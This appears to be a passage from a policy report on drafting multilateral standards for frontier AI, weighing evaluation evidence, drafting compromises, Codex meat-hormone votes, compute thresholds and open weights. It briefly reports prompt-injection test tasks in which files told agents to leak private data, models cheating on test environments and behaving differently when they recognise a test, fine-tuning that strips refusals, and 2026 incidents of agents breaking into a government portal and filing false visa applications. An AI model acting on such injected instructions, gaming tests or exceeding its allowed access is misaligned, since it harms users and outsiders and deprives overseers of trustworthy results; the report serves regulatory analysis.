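The rest is a problem of definition, which is easier to solve. A regulator worried about hacking might reasonably treat a successful exploit of the test environment as evidence of skill, but one interested in how much ordinary software work the model can automate should not. Drafters can choose a rule for each purpose and require laboratories to report the result under the other rule as well. This would make results comparable, though not necessarily accurate.

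The evaluation's conditions would also be unacceptable in a validation trial. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the staff were checking only for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether models help novices in a laboratory

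For biological weapons, the natural requirement is a limit on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the ordinary internet, and one could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus.

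Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The chatbot group did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a chatbot multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

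This evidence could not be used to enforce a rule that a model must not raise a novice's chance of success by more than half, because the interval runs from a chatbot reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The interval is this wide mainly because so few people finished. By a standard calculation, a trial would need over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. It would also take months, and the models in this trial were out of date before the results appeared.

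Written tests are far cheaper. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, developed by the company Scale AI with the US government's AI institute. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two thirds. Laboratories can repeat such a test in days. But models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks before the trial, and access to them still made little difference to who finished it. A high score on a written test is therefore little more than a reason to study a model more closely.

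### Whether agents behave safely, and who grades them

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU. It is the closest thing to a group that could run ring trials for AI. It held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, as UK AISI notes. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

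The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one of which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In that part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. One model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%.

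Laboratories often use a second model to grade an agent's work, because human graders are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language, and were usually more lenient. In a typical dispute, an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. Humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. If a law required agents to refuse 95% of fraudulent tasks, the 5% of failures it allowed would be smaller than the disagreement over the grades. Singapore AISI has since run a smaller exercise with its South Korean counterpart to study such inconsistencies more closely.

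In the exercise, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes mostly graded the outputs, so it was not a ring trial in the chemists' sense. It shows how far graders agree, but gives much less evidence about whether different laboratories would get the same outputs. Each score also came from a single run.

The part on cybersecurity suggests that one run per task is too few. The British, Australian and EU institutes gave two other models ten attempts at each task in two sets of hacking puzzles. In the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 45 tasks and the other on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a standard could reasonably start by requiring five. Seah and colleagues found that changing the instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate most, so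 two regulators using different respectable benchmarks could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### How far a model gets in a cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute has built more realistic tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. The attack takes 32 steps on the range that imitates a company's network and seven on the one that imitates an industrial control system. The institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

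On the ranges, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. In the joint exercise, by contrast, the models gained almost nothing beyond one million. That exercise would have seemed to support a standard that fixed the budget at one million tokens, but such a standard would have seriously underestimated a stronger model on a longer attack. Drafters should therefore require laboratories to increase the budget until results stop improving, or to report that results were still improving at the largest budget they tested.

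The ranges make a better regulatory test than the puzzles because their steps are easy to count and resemble a real intrusion. Nobody defends the simulated networks, though, so finishing all 32 steps shows that a model could attack a poorly protected company but gives little evidence about whether it could attack a bank with a security team on duty.

### What the evidence supports

In July 2026 the Network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators define in advance what they want to measure, justify their choice of test, check automatic grades against a sample of human ones, and record every change to the procedure. These rules are sound, but the guidance covers only automatically graded tests that others have already built. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, uplift studies, the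 interpretation of results, and tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way).

Those are largely the subjects that politicians care about. The signatories of November's Paris Call want to build on the Network's work, with a focus on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, according to ABC Color. The Network plans to work on agents next. The EU's code of practice already requires evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold outside the test, according to NAAIMES. Developers that signed the code have therefore promised more than the science can reliably deliver. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the specific setting of a test, in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Models may also behave differently when they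 recognise a test.

Graded on this evidence, some possible requirements come out as follows.

| Draft requirement | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with each test result the model version, number of attempts, token budget and treatment of cheating | Ready | An auditor can compare the publication with the logs |
| Run the model on an agreed cyber range and report how far it gets | Usable for now | Steps are easy to count, but the network has no defenders |
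| Answer an agreed set of dual-use chemistry questions, with a high score leading to further study | Usable for now | Cheap to repeat, but the link to harm is unproven |
| Agents must refuse 95% of fraudulent tasks | Waiting for research | Graders disagree too often |
| No release above a time horizon of 24 hours | Waiting for research | One model falls on both sides of the limit |
| The model must not raise a novice's chance of making a virus by more than half | Waiting for research | The best estimate runs from a reduction to more than a doubling |
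| The model must have no tendency to evade control | Waiting for research | Institutes have no agreed way to test for tendencies |

The pattern is not encouraging. Requirements to test and disclose do well, while those that would actually stop a dangerous release do badly.

### What the scientific bodies say is missing

Three international efforts have described the gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, surveys the evidence and describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025, a research agenda by more than 100 researchers and officials, groups its priorities into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It also calls for a science of measurement for AI, with precise and repeatable methods. The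 UN's scientific panel warned in July 2026 that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

The survey and the Singapore agenda agree that measurement is weak, and because such large groups wrote them, it is hard for a government to dismiss the point as one laboratory's opinion. The survey helps a drafter grade a clause, because it collects evidence on what tests can and can't do. The Singapore agenda helps with deciding what to fund. But its priorities are broad, since it wasn't written to answer a drafting committee's questions, and somebody has to turn them into specific ones. For example, "repeatable measurement" has to become something like "do five institutes that test the same model on the same cyber range report the same number of steps?"

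The institutes' list is closer to what a committee needs. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) leaves open how much detail evaluators should share, how flexible their report templates should be, and how to test a whole system instead of the model alone. In NIST (2026), the American institute called even the agreed points a "preliminary consensus".

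Deciding how much of a test to share is difficult. A second laboratory needs the questions to repeat the test, but if they leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores become meaningless. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. Canada's institute recommends being open about purpose and method while withholding sensitive data, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NIST has set up a programme in which it keeps the data and developers bring their models to it (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). This protects the test but requires everyone else to trust a single laboratory. A multilateral group could have two or three institutes hold the same secret questions and test independently, much as ring trials use coded samples.

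### What a drafter can do with a gap

Leaving the clause out is always possible, but drafters have better options.

To write an interim method, drafters name the best existing test, settle its arbitrary choices, and label it provisional. The hydrogen rules did this by relying on national crash tests. For cyberattacks, an AI standard could name a particular cyber range, require five attempts, and specify how to raise the token budget.

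A process duty requires actions from the developer rather than setting a limit on the model. While nobody can measure uplift precisely, a text could require the developer to have outside biologists examine the model before release, record what they tried, and give the regulator written reasons for going ahead. An auditor can check whether the developer did each of these things.

A review date requires governments to return to the clause. If the clause lapses when they don't, companies that dislike it gain from delay, but if a cautious interim rule stays in force until better evidence replaces it, those companies have a reason to pay for the evidence. The rule for hydrogen tanks gave manufacturers this reason, since they could expect a lower required burst pressure only if the data supported it.

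A funded research request sets out a question that an experiment could answer, along with a budget, a deadline and a responsible laboratory. The 1998 vehicle agreement does not provide for such requests. The French institute's advice on scarce resources would help in choosing the questions. The institute advises first identifying which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision. By that standard, a larger trial with novices is worth paying for only if governments have agreed what they would do if the uplift were 1.2 and what they would do if it were 2.

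A request for a ring trial, in which the Network and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) test the same openly available models, deserves priority for political reasons. The ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, adopted its own standard for benchmarking AI models in March 2025, and Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn it into a testing system. China does not belong to the Network. If the two groups develop separate tests, each will have grounds to reject the other's results. A ring trial would be fairly cheap, and neither side would have to accept the other's rules first.

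The four devices work best together. A clause on cyberattacks might read:

> 1. Before release, the developer shall test the model by the interim method in the annex and send the regulator the full results, including any attempts at cheating.
>
> 2. If a result is above the reference level, the developer shall commission an independent assessment. Such a result shall not by itself prohibit release.
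>
> 3. The parties shall fund a trial of the interim method in at least five laboratories and publish the results within 18 months.
>
> 4. The parties shall then confirm, amend or replace the method. Until they do, paragraphs 1 and 2 remain in force.

### Whether process duties hide ignorance

Critics of process duties have a serious complaint that a company can meet a duty to "assess and mitigate" by holding meetings, hiring consultants and producing a long document without anybody knowing whether the model is safer. A limit is at least a claim that somebody can refute. After an accident, the document protects the company because the company did everything the law asked. The regulator also comes under less pressure to fund research, because text now fills what would have been an obvious gap. The document-heavy evaluations under the Common Criteria support the complaint.

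Defenders can answer that a premature limit makes ignorance even harder to see. A rule against horizons above 24 hours looks scientific, and few readers would guess that a decision about how to treat cheating could reverse the verdict. A process duty also produces information. If ten developers must run the same interim test and hand over the results, regulators will know far more after two years than if they had waited.

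That answer holds only for duties that produce comparable results and send them to someone who will study them. A duty to have a risk policy produces no such results, so the critics are right about that duty. Their complaint should not apply to the clause above, because that clause prescribes the test, requires full results and commits the parties to a trial of the method.

Drafters could add a note to each process duty in the text, stating which measurement the duty stands in for, why nobody can make that measurement yet, and which laboratory is working on it. This would not guarantee progress, as the ship auditors' long-open observation shows. But outsiders could see which work was still missing, and a company or government that wanted to present a process duty as proof of safety would have to explain away the note beside it.

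## Settling contested issues in the text

Drafters need to know what a dispute is about before they choose wording to settle it. A ring trial can show whether five laboratories get the same result from the same test, but not how good a result is good enough or whose companies should bear the cost of a rule. If drafters treat every disagreement as a gap in the research, they will commission studies that don't change anyone's position.

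### Facts, tolerance and money

A dispute over facts is about what happens in the world, such as whether models trained with a certain amount of computing power can break into a company's network. A dispute over risk tolerance is about how much danger to accept. Two governments may agree that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and still disagree about whether to allow it. A dispute over gains and losses is about who pays for a rule and who profits from it.

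Drafters can separate factual disputes from other kinds by asking each government what evidence would change its position. If a government can describe an experiment that would, the dispute is at least partly factual. If no result would, more research won't settle it, and the drafters can ask whether the government would take the same view if the affected companies were foreign. They won't always get an honest answer, because citing scientific uncertainty looks better than admitting a wish to protect exporters' sales. Most disputes are partly factual and partly not, and it helps to separate the parts because the factual one may be solvable even when the rest isn't.

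### Six drafting devices

| Device | How it works | Dispute it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketed text | Drafters put rival wordings in square brackets and carry on with the rest | Any, for a limited time | Nobody has a duty until the brackets go, and a government can keep one open as a bargaining chip |
| Optional levels of strictness | The text offers two or more levels, and each state picks one | Risk tolerance, if the danger stays mostly inside the state that picks | Companies face different rules, and the lowest level may become the usual one |
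| Phases | Governments adopt what they agree on and set a date for the rest | Facts, if evidence is on its way | The gap may stay open for years |
| Reservation | A state joins but declares that a particular clause does not apply to it | Gains and losses that affect one or two states | With enough reservations, a treaty has members but no duties |
| Delegation to an expert group | Governments let specialists set a number or choose a method | Facts | Specialists may end up deciding how much risk the public should bear |
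| Vote | A majority adopts the text over the objections of the rest | Choices where almost any common answer is better than none | The losers may ignore the result |

A bracketed clause might require a developer to submit its test results "[before training] [before release]". The brackets mark what ministers still have to decide. Many brackets concern small matters. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, settled one by deleting the word "acid" from the scope of a standard on casein, a milk protein.

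In aviation, a state can file a difference, which works much like a reservation except that the state can file it at any time. The vehicle agreement requires consensus on global regulations rather than a majority vote.

The six devices are poorly suited to disputes over gains and losses because none of them compensates anyone. These disputes usually end with some form of compensation, such as a longer deadline, technical help or better market access.

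Any compromise can fail by requiring nothing in practice. A clause that requires independent testing "where appropriate" will attract more signatures than one that always requires it, but the developer probably decides what is appropriate. Drafters can check a compromise by naming at least one company that would have to change its practices to comply.

### Two narrow votes on meat

Codex is a good test case for voting because its members have voted on disputes they couldn't settle by consensus. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), founded it in 1963. Its standards are voluntary and cover matters such as how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. The Commission normally adopts them by consensus, but if a member asks for a vote, a simple majority is enough.

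A separate committee of independent scientists assesses the drugs. The report of a trade panel, WTO (1997), describes its method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Find the highest dose that has no observable effect on the most suitable test animal.
2. Divide the dose by a safety factor, typically 100, to get an amount that a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk.
3. Set a limit on residues that keeps people who eat the meat below that amount.

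If the dose in animals were 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, dividing it by 100 would give a limit of 0.6 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram adult. Even the experts' number reflects some tolerance for risk, because choosing 100 instead of 1,000 is partly a decision about how cautious to be.

The hormones in the 1995 vote make cattle grow faster. American farmers used them, while the European Community had banned them in the 1980s, along with imports of meat from treated animals. The scientists had concluded in 1987 that residues of three natural hormones were unlikely to harm anyone if farmers used them properly. They saw no need for a numerical limit, because human bodies produce the same hormones in far larger amounts. They recommended limits for two synthetic hormones. In 1991 Codex voted on standards for four of the five hormones and did not adopt them.

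The Codex Alimentarius Commission took up the question again in July 1995. According to its report of the session, Spain moved on behalf of the EU to postpone the decision and lost by 28 votes to 31. The United States asked for a secret ballot, and the Commission adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer protested that a secret ballot contradicted the Commission's commitment to transparency. He added that the Community might rethink its participation, but several European governments dissociated themselves from that threat.

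Part of the dispute was over which reasons should count in deciding on a standard. At the same session, the Commission adopted four principles on the role of science. One of them lets a member that agrees on the necessary level of health protection, but has other objections, decline to accept a standard without blocking it. The European countries wanted to delete that principle, presumably so that their other objections would count in the decision itself.

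The evidence could support either side. Dr Lucier, one of the scientists who advised the trade panel in 1997, described a woman whose natural hormones occupy 30% of her oestrogen receptors. Eating meat from animals treated with growth hormones might raise the figure to 30.01% or 30.001%. He called any additional damage "remarkably close to zero" but said that nobody could rule it out. An exporter can fairly say that such meat is safe, and a government that sees no benefit to its consumers in the hormones can fairly refuse even a tiny risk.

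The vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean, was even closer. The expert committee had assessed the additive in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended limits. In July 2012 the Commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) states that this time the EU asked for the secret ballot.

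The American delegation thought the scientists had resolved everything except a limit for lung tissue, and that the remaining opposition was mostly about consumer concerns. But the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), a set of draft conclusions for EU ministers, cited persisting scientific uncertainty as well as ethical concerns about animal health and welfare. The missing limit was also a real gap in the evidence for countries where people eat lungs. The dispute over animal welfare is hard to classify because it is about which harms count, so a better estimate of the danger to people would not settle it.

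### What the votes achieved

Codex standards had more legal weight by 1995 than their voluntary status suggests. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a national rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful. The United States and Canada challenged the European hormone ban and won before a panel in 1997. The panel treated Codex standards as mandatory, according to a European Commission statement that the University of Reading reproduces.

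The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that view in 1998 and held that governments may choose a higher level of protection than the international standard. But it upheld the finding that the EU's risk assessment had not dealt specifically with residues in meat, as CORDIS's *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones* reports. The EU therefore lost mainly because of a weakness in its evidence and would probably have lost even without the Codex vote. A WTO representative told another Codex Alimentarius Commission session that governments might have to justify a national rule even where no Codex text exists.

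The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 the United States and Canada received permission to put 100% duties on EU exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million, respectively, according to antidumping.vn's *WTO Appeals body rejects claim that EU hormones ban breaks WTO rules*. The sanctions were still in place in November 2008 (WTO 2008). In 2009 the EU and the United States eased the dispute with a deal that left their positions on hormones unchanged. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle, and the United States scaled back its sanctions.

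The ractopamine standard did not open the main closed markets either. The EU kept its import ban. By early 2013 China wanted test reports showing that American pork was free of the drug, according to The National Provisioner. Euromeat News' *Third US pork producer to denounce ractopamine use* reports that Hormel eventually followed Tyson and JBS in dropping ractopamine to reach Chinese customers. Taiwan did announce permitted levels for beef about six weeks after the vote (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*), but it may have been planning to do so anyway.

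A third vote, held in 2023 on another growth promoter, zilpaterol, shows most clearly that the facts were not the main problem. According to Leprêtre (2024), members accepted the scientists' assessment almost unanimously and still split by 88 votes to 49. Britain had proposed a footnote limiting trade in the meat to countries that agreed to it. Some delegations objected that this would create "second class standards", and others pointed out that the standards were already voluntary. Several developing countries wanted the limits because they needed a number against which to check imported meat.

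| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cattle hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

After the ractopamine vote, some EU governments wanted Codex to require a large majority. A two-thirds rule would have blocked all three standards, so the countries that wanted a reference number would have had none. Waiting for consensus has the same effect. In 1995 the Codex Commission voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that raises milk production. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that the Commission was still holding the draft at the last step twenty years later, after a third expert assessment.

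Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, warns that majority voting may undermine the universality of food standards and the Commission's legitimacy. The record partly supports him. Voting produced limits that willing countries could use, but it had little effect on the countries that lost. In an AI text, a vote would therefore suit matters on which outvoted governments give up little, such as the severity scale on an incident form. It would be a bad way to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be, because outvoted governments could decline to apply the result.

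### What triggers the duties

Most laws and treaty proposals on frontier AI start with training computation, which engineers count in operations such as additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in a model by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model with 300 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

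*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives the main argument for this test. Governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, whereas the developer knows in advance how much computation training will take. Computation is also fairly easy to detect because it requires chips from a few suppliers.

Critics reply that the link between computation and capability is an observed trend and could weaken. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to get the same capability, so a limit that made sense one year no longer covers all dangerous models the next. These critics would rather regulate models by what they can do. Others want the rules to depend on company size, so that universities and start-ups can experiment without having to set up a compliance department.

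OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, shows how much the tests differ. Belfield estimates that training it took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposals in the table come from the review in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and the capability test is hypothetical, based on the British institute's cyber range.

| Test | Threshold | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty proposal | 10²¹ operations | Covered 20,000 times over |
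| Trager and colleagues' proposal | 10²⁴ operations | Covered |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Covered |
| Bilge's proposed ban on development | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations | Narrowly escapes the ban |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| Company size, as in SB 53's extra duties | $500 million in annual revenue | OpenAI is large enough, but a start-up with the same model would not be |
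| Capability | 10 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company | Probably not covered |

The last result is a reasonable guess, because a model released more than a year after GPT-4 averaged fewer than two steps. The EU's threshold therefore covers a model that is weak by 2026 standards, but would exclude a newer model that did far better on the range with half the computation. Company size is the least informative test, because the developer's revenue does not change the harm to the owner of a hacked server.

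Even the computation test needs to define which training counts. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training and another 5 × 10²⁴ to teach the model to use tools, the total exceeds 10²⁵, although neither stage does on its own. SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold. A text that didn't specify this would let developers avoid the threshold by splitting their training into stages.

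This dispute is largely factual, so governments could reasonably delegate it to an expert group, within limits they set. A workable compromise would use computation as a simple first filter. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have to notify its regulator and run an agreed set of tests. The results would determine whether the developer must also meet more expensive requirements, such as an outside assessment. The expert group could add a smaller model to the list if it performed unusually well, much as the European Commission can under the AI Act. Smaller companies could file less paperwork, but they would still have to run the tests.

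Governments that prefer 10²⁶ would give up little by accepting the lower threshold, because notification and testing cost far less than a training run of that size. If they insisted on the higher figure, the drafters should at least check which existing models the clause covers and publish the list. If it covers none, the threshold postpones these requirements, and the drafters should say so in the text. They should do the same for the second step, which would never start if governments failed to agree on the test results that trigger it.

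### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can run and modify them. People who want stricter rules for these open-weight models argue that publication is irreversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It also can't see how those people use the model. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a little further training can remove a model's refusals.

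Defenders of open weights answer that independent researchers can examine these models properly, and that a hospital can run one without sending patient data to a foreign company. They also see open models as protection against dependence. The American directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign users, strengthened this argument, because a ministry with its own copy of a model could have kept using it.

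The evidence on the danger of open-weight models is mixed. The self-spreading worm from the University of Toronto showed that the danger is more than theoretical. But the biology trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 chatbots without safety filters, which are roughly what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards from an open model. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended monitoring.

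Provisions that let states differ, such as reservations and optional levels of strictness, work badly for a ban on publishing dangerous models. If 29 states prohibit publication and a thirtieth makes a reservation, a developer can publish the model there, and people in the other 29 can download it the same day. The ban will protect almost nobody unless it is in the common core.

A common rule could set the same limit on danger for closed-weight and open-weight models but vary the test. Testers would evaluate closed-weight models with the safeguards that customers will encounter, and open-weight models after specialists had tried to remove the safeguards, because users will be able to do the same. The developer of an open-weight model could also offer it as a hosted service for, say, 90 days before publishing the weights. Regulators would then have some experience of the model while the developer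 could still withdraw it.

Small developers would bear most of the cost of the extra testing, so states that want open models should help pay for it. The compromise would constrain developers that want to do business in the participating states, but it would not stop a company elsewhere from publishing a model online. This is a serious weakness while the United States and China stay outside, and changing the text will not fix it.

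### Before or after release

Product laws normally apply when a company puts a product on the market. The EU's AI Act largely follows this pattern by excluding research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

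Developers who want obligations to start late say that training is research. They say that they often don't know what a model will be able to do, that most experiments never become products, and that reporting each one would give regulators a lot of useless paperwork. They also worry that early reports will reveal their plans to competitors. Supporters of an early start answer that thieves can steal a model before its release and that an AI agent can cause damage from inside a laboratory.

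The incidents of 2026 settled the factual part of this argument by showing that unreleased models can harm outsiders. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, and Anthropic's model filed its false visa applications during a test. The incidents are much less informative about whether governments should control training itself, because the damage came from models that could act on other people's systems, not from training them.

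Belfield describes how early controls could develop, starting with companies notifying the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment before training, and eventually they might need approval, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches do. The comparison with rockets is limited because an engineer can calculate where a failed rocket might land, but a developer can't yet predict which capabilities a training run will produce. A regulator would therefore often have to rely on a guess when approving a run.

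Drafters could split the clause into a core and an optional level. The core would apply as soon as a model can reach a computer system that its developer does not own, whether or not the developer intends it to. The developer would then have to restrict the model's access, keep records of its actions and report incidents. The optional level would let a state require notification or approval before training.

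> A developer shall apply the controls in this part to any frontier model that can act on an outside system, from the first day it can do so.

The phrase "can act" matters because a clause about intended access would not have covered the visa incident, in which Anthropic meant its model to use only a practice form. Under the wording above, controls would have applied to Anthropic's test from the start, and to the research task that led OpenAI's agent to the Medicare portal.

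This core would constrain every large developer, since nearly all of them now test agents that use the internet. The optional level is less impressive, because a state with no frontier developers loses nothing by adopting a strict approval regime for training. The number of states that choose it would therefore be a poor measure of its effect. It matters mainly in the few countries where companies train frontier models, and those countries have the most to lose from it.

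### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some danger remains however well a developer tests and protects a model, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. Under the companies' own frameworks, the developer decides. Developers can argue that a slow regulator would deprive the public of useful technology. The objection to letting them decide is that they earn the revenue while other people bear most of the harm.

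The distinction matters because each developer could defend the risk it accepts without anyone having agreed to the total. If ten developers each accept an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year and 9.5% over ten years.

Some researchers would influence the decision by changing who carries the burden of proof. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous before they can stop it, and he wants tests that would convince them and the public. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The choice has large consequences because the tests are too weak to prove much about a model, so whoever carries the burden of proof usually loses.

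Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually authorise the release of high-risk models based on independent tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* goes further and proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes should have authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. This would deal with the problem of the total, since one body would see all the models. It would also give foreign officials a veto over American and Chinese companies, which neither government is likely to grant.

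Delegating the whole question to experts would not settle whether a risk of 1% a year is tolerable. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Codex sensibly has scientists assess the danger and governments set the standard, although the safety factor blurs the line between the two roles.

An AI text could use the same division. A joint expert group would estimate the remaining risk of each model, state how uncertain each estimate is, and add up the estimates across developers. The regulator in the developer's home country would decide whether to accept the risk and would publish its reasons. Other participating governments could ask the regulator to reconsider and could keep the model off their own markets. If the home country had not joined, each participating government would decide only about its own market.

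This is the weakest of the four compromises. A lenient regulator could approve everything, and refusing to buy a model gives little protection against an agent that breaks into servers abroad. The compromise would still move the final decision from the developer to any government that agreed to make it. Publishing the total might also embarrass governments that had each approved a small share of a large risk. For now, a stronger rule belongs in brackets, with the names of the governments that support it, so that nobody reads the weaker rule as agreement that the risk is acceptable.

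### Secrecy and military use

States normally keep defence out of such agreements. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention has similar exceptions. A general exclusion in a frontier AI text would weaken all four compromises:

- A defence ministry could train a model with 10²⁶ operations without notifying anyone.
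- An intelligence agency could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and keep the results of its tests to itself.
- A secret model might never have a release date, so a rule that starts at release would never apply to it.
- Regulators and foreign governments would have to judge the remaining risk without the classified evidence, which is likely to concern the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

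Drafters can limit the damage from a military exemption by excluding certain activities instead of certain models. If a company sells the same model to banks and to an army, the company should still have to test the model and report on it, and only the army's use would fall outside the text. When test results are secret, a government could confirm that a named institute had run the agreed test and whether the model passed the reference level, without disclosing the details. Other governments would have to take its word for this. A model that a state built solely for its armed forces would remain outside the rules altogether.

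## Speed, revision and who takes part

Governments could settle every dispute over a rule on frontier models and still finish it too late. The argument that drafting is too slow for AI has four premises:

1. States and standards bodies need two to four years to write a technical text and bring it into use.
2. Frontier models change a great deal in that time.
3. Once the models have changed, the text no longer fits them.
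4. Correcting the text takes about as long as writing it.

If all four hold, a multilateral standard is out of date from its first day, and governments would do better to leave the subject to national regulators, who can move faster.

### How long drafting takes

ISO's time limit depends on the route a committee chooses. *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives up to 36 months for the default route and as little as nine for the shortest, which goes straight from the proposal to a full draft for voting. ISO starts counting only after its members approve the project, so the limit excludes the ballot on the proposal, which normally takes 12 weeks.

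An aviation standard typically takes about two years to go from proposal to adoption, according to ICAO. An ICAO flow chart shows the standard taking effect about four months after adoption and applying about four months after that. Amendments to SOLAS, the shipping convention, take 18 to 24 months to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*, not counting the time governments spend drafting them.

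The European standard on quality management for AI, EN 18286, took longer than any of these. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) shows that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and applied from 14 October.

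| Text | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to application | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO standard | 9 to 36 months, plus about 3 for the ballot on the proposal | None, since anyone may use it once ISO publishes it | 12 to 39 months |
| Aviation standard | About 24 months | About 8 months | About 32 months |
| SOLAS amendment | Varies | 18 to 24 months | 18 to 24 months, plus drafting |
| European standard EN 18286 | 38 months from the Commission's request | 3 months | 41 months |

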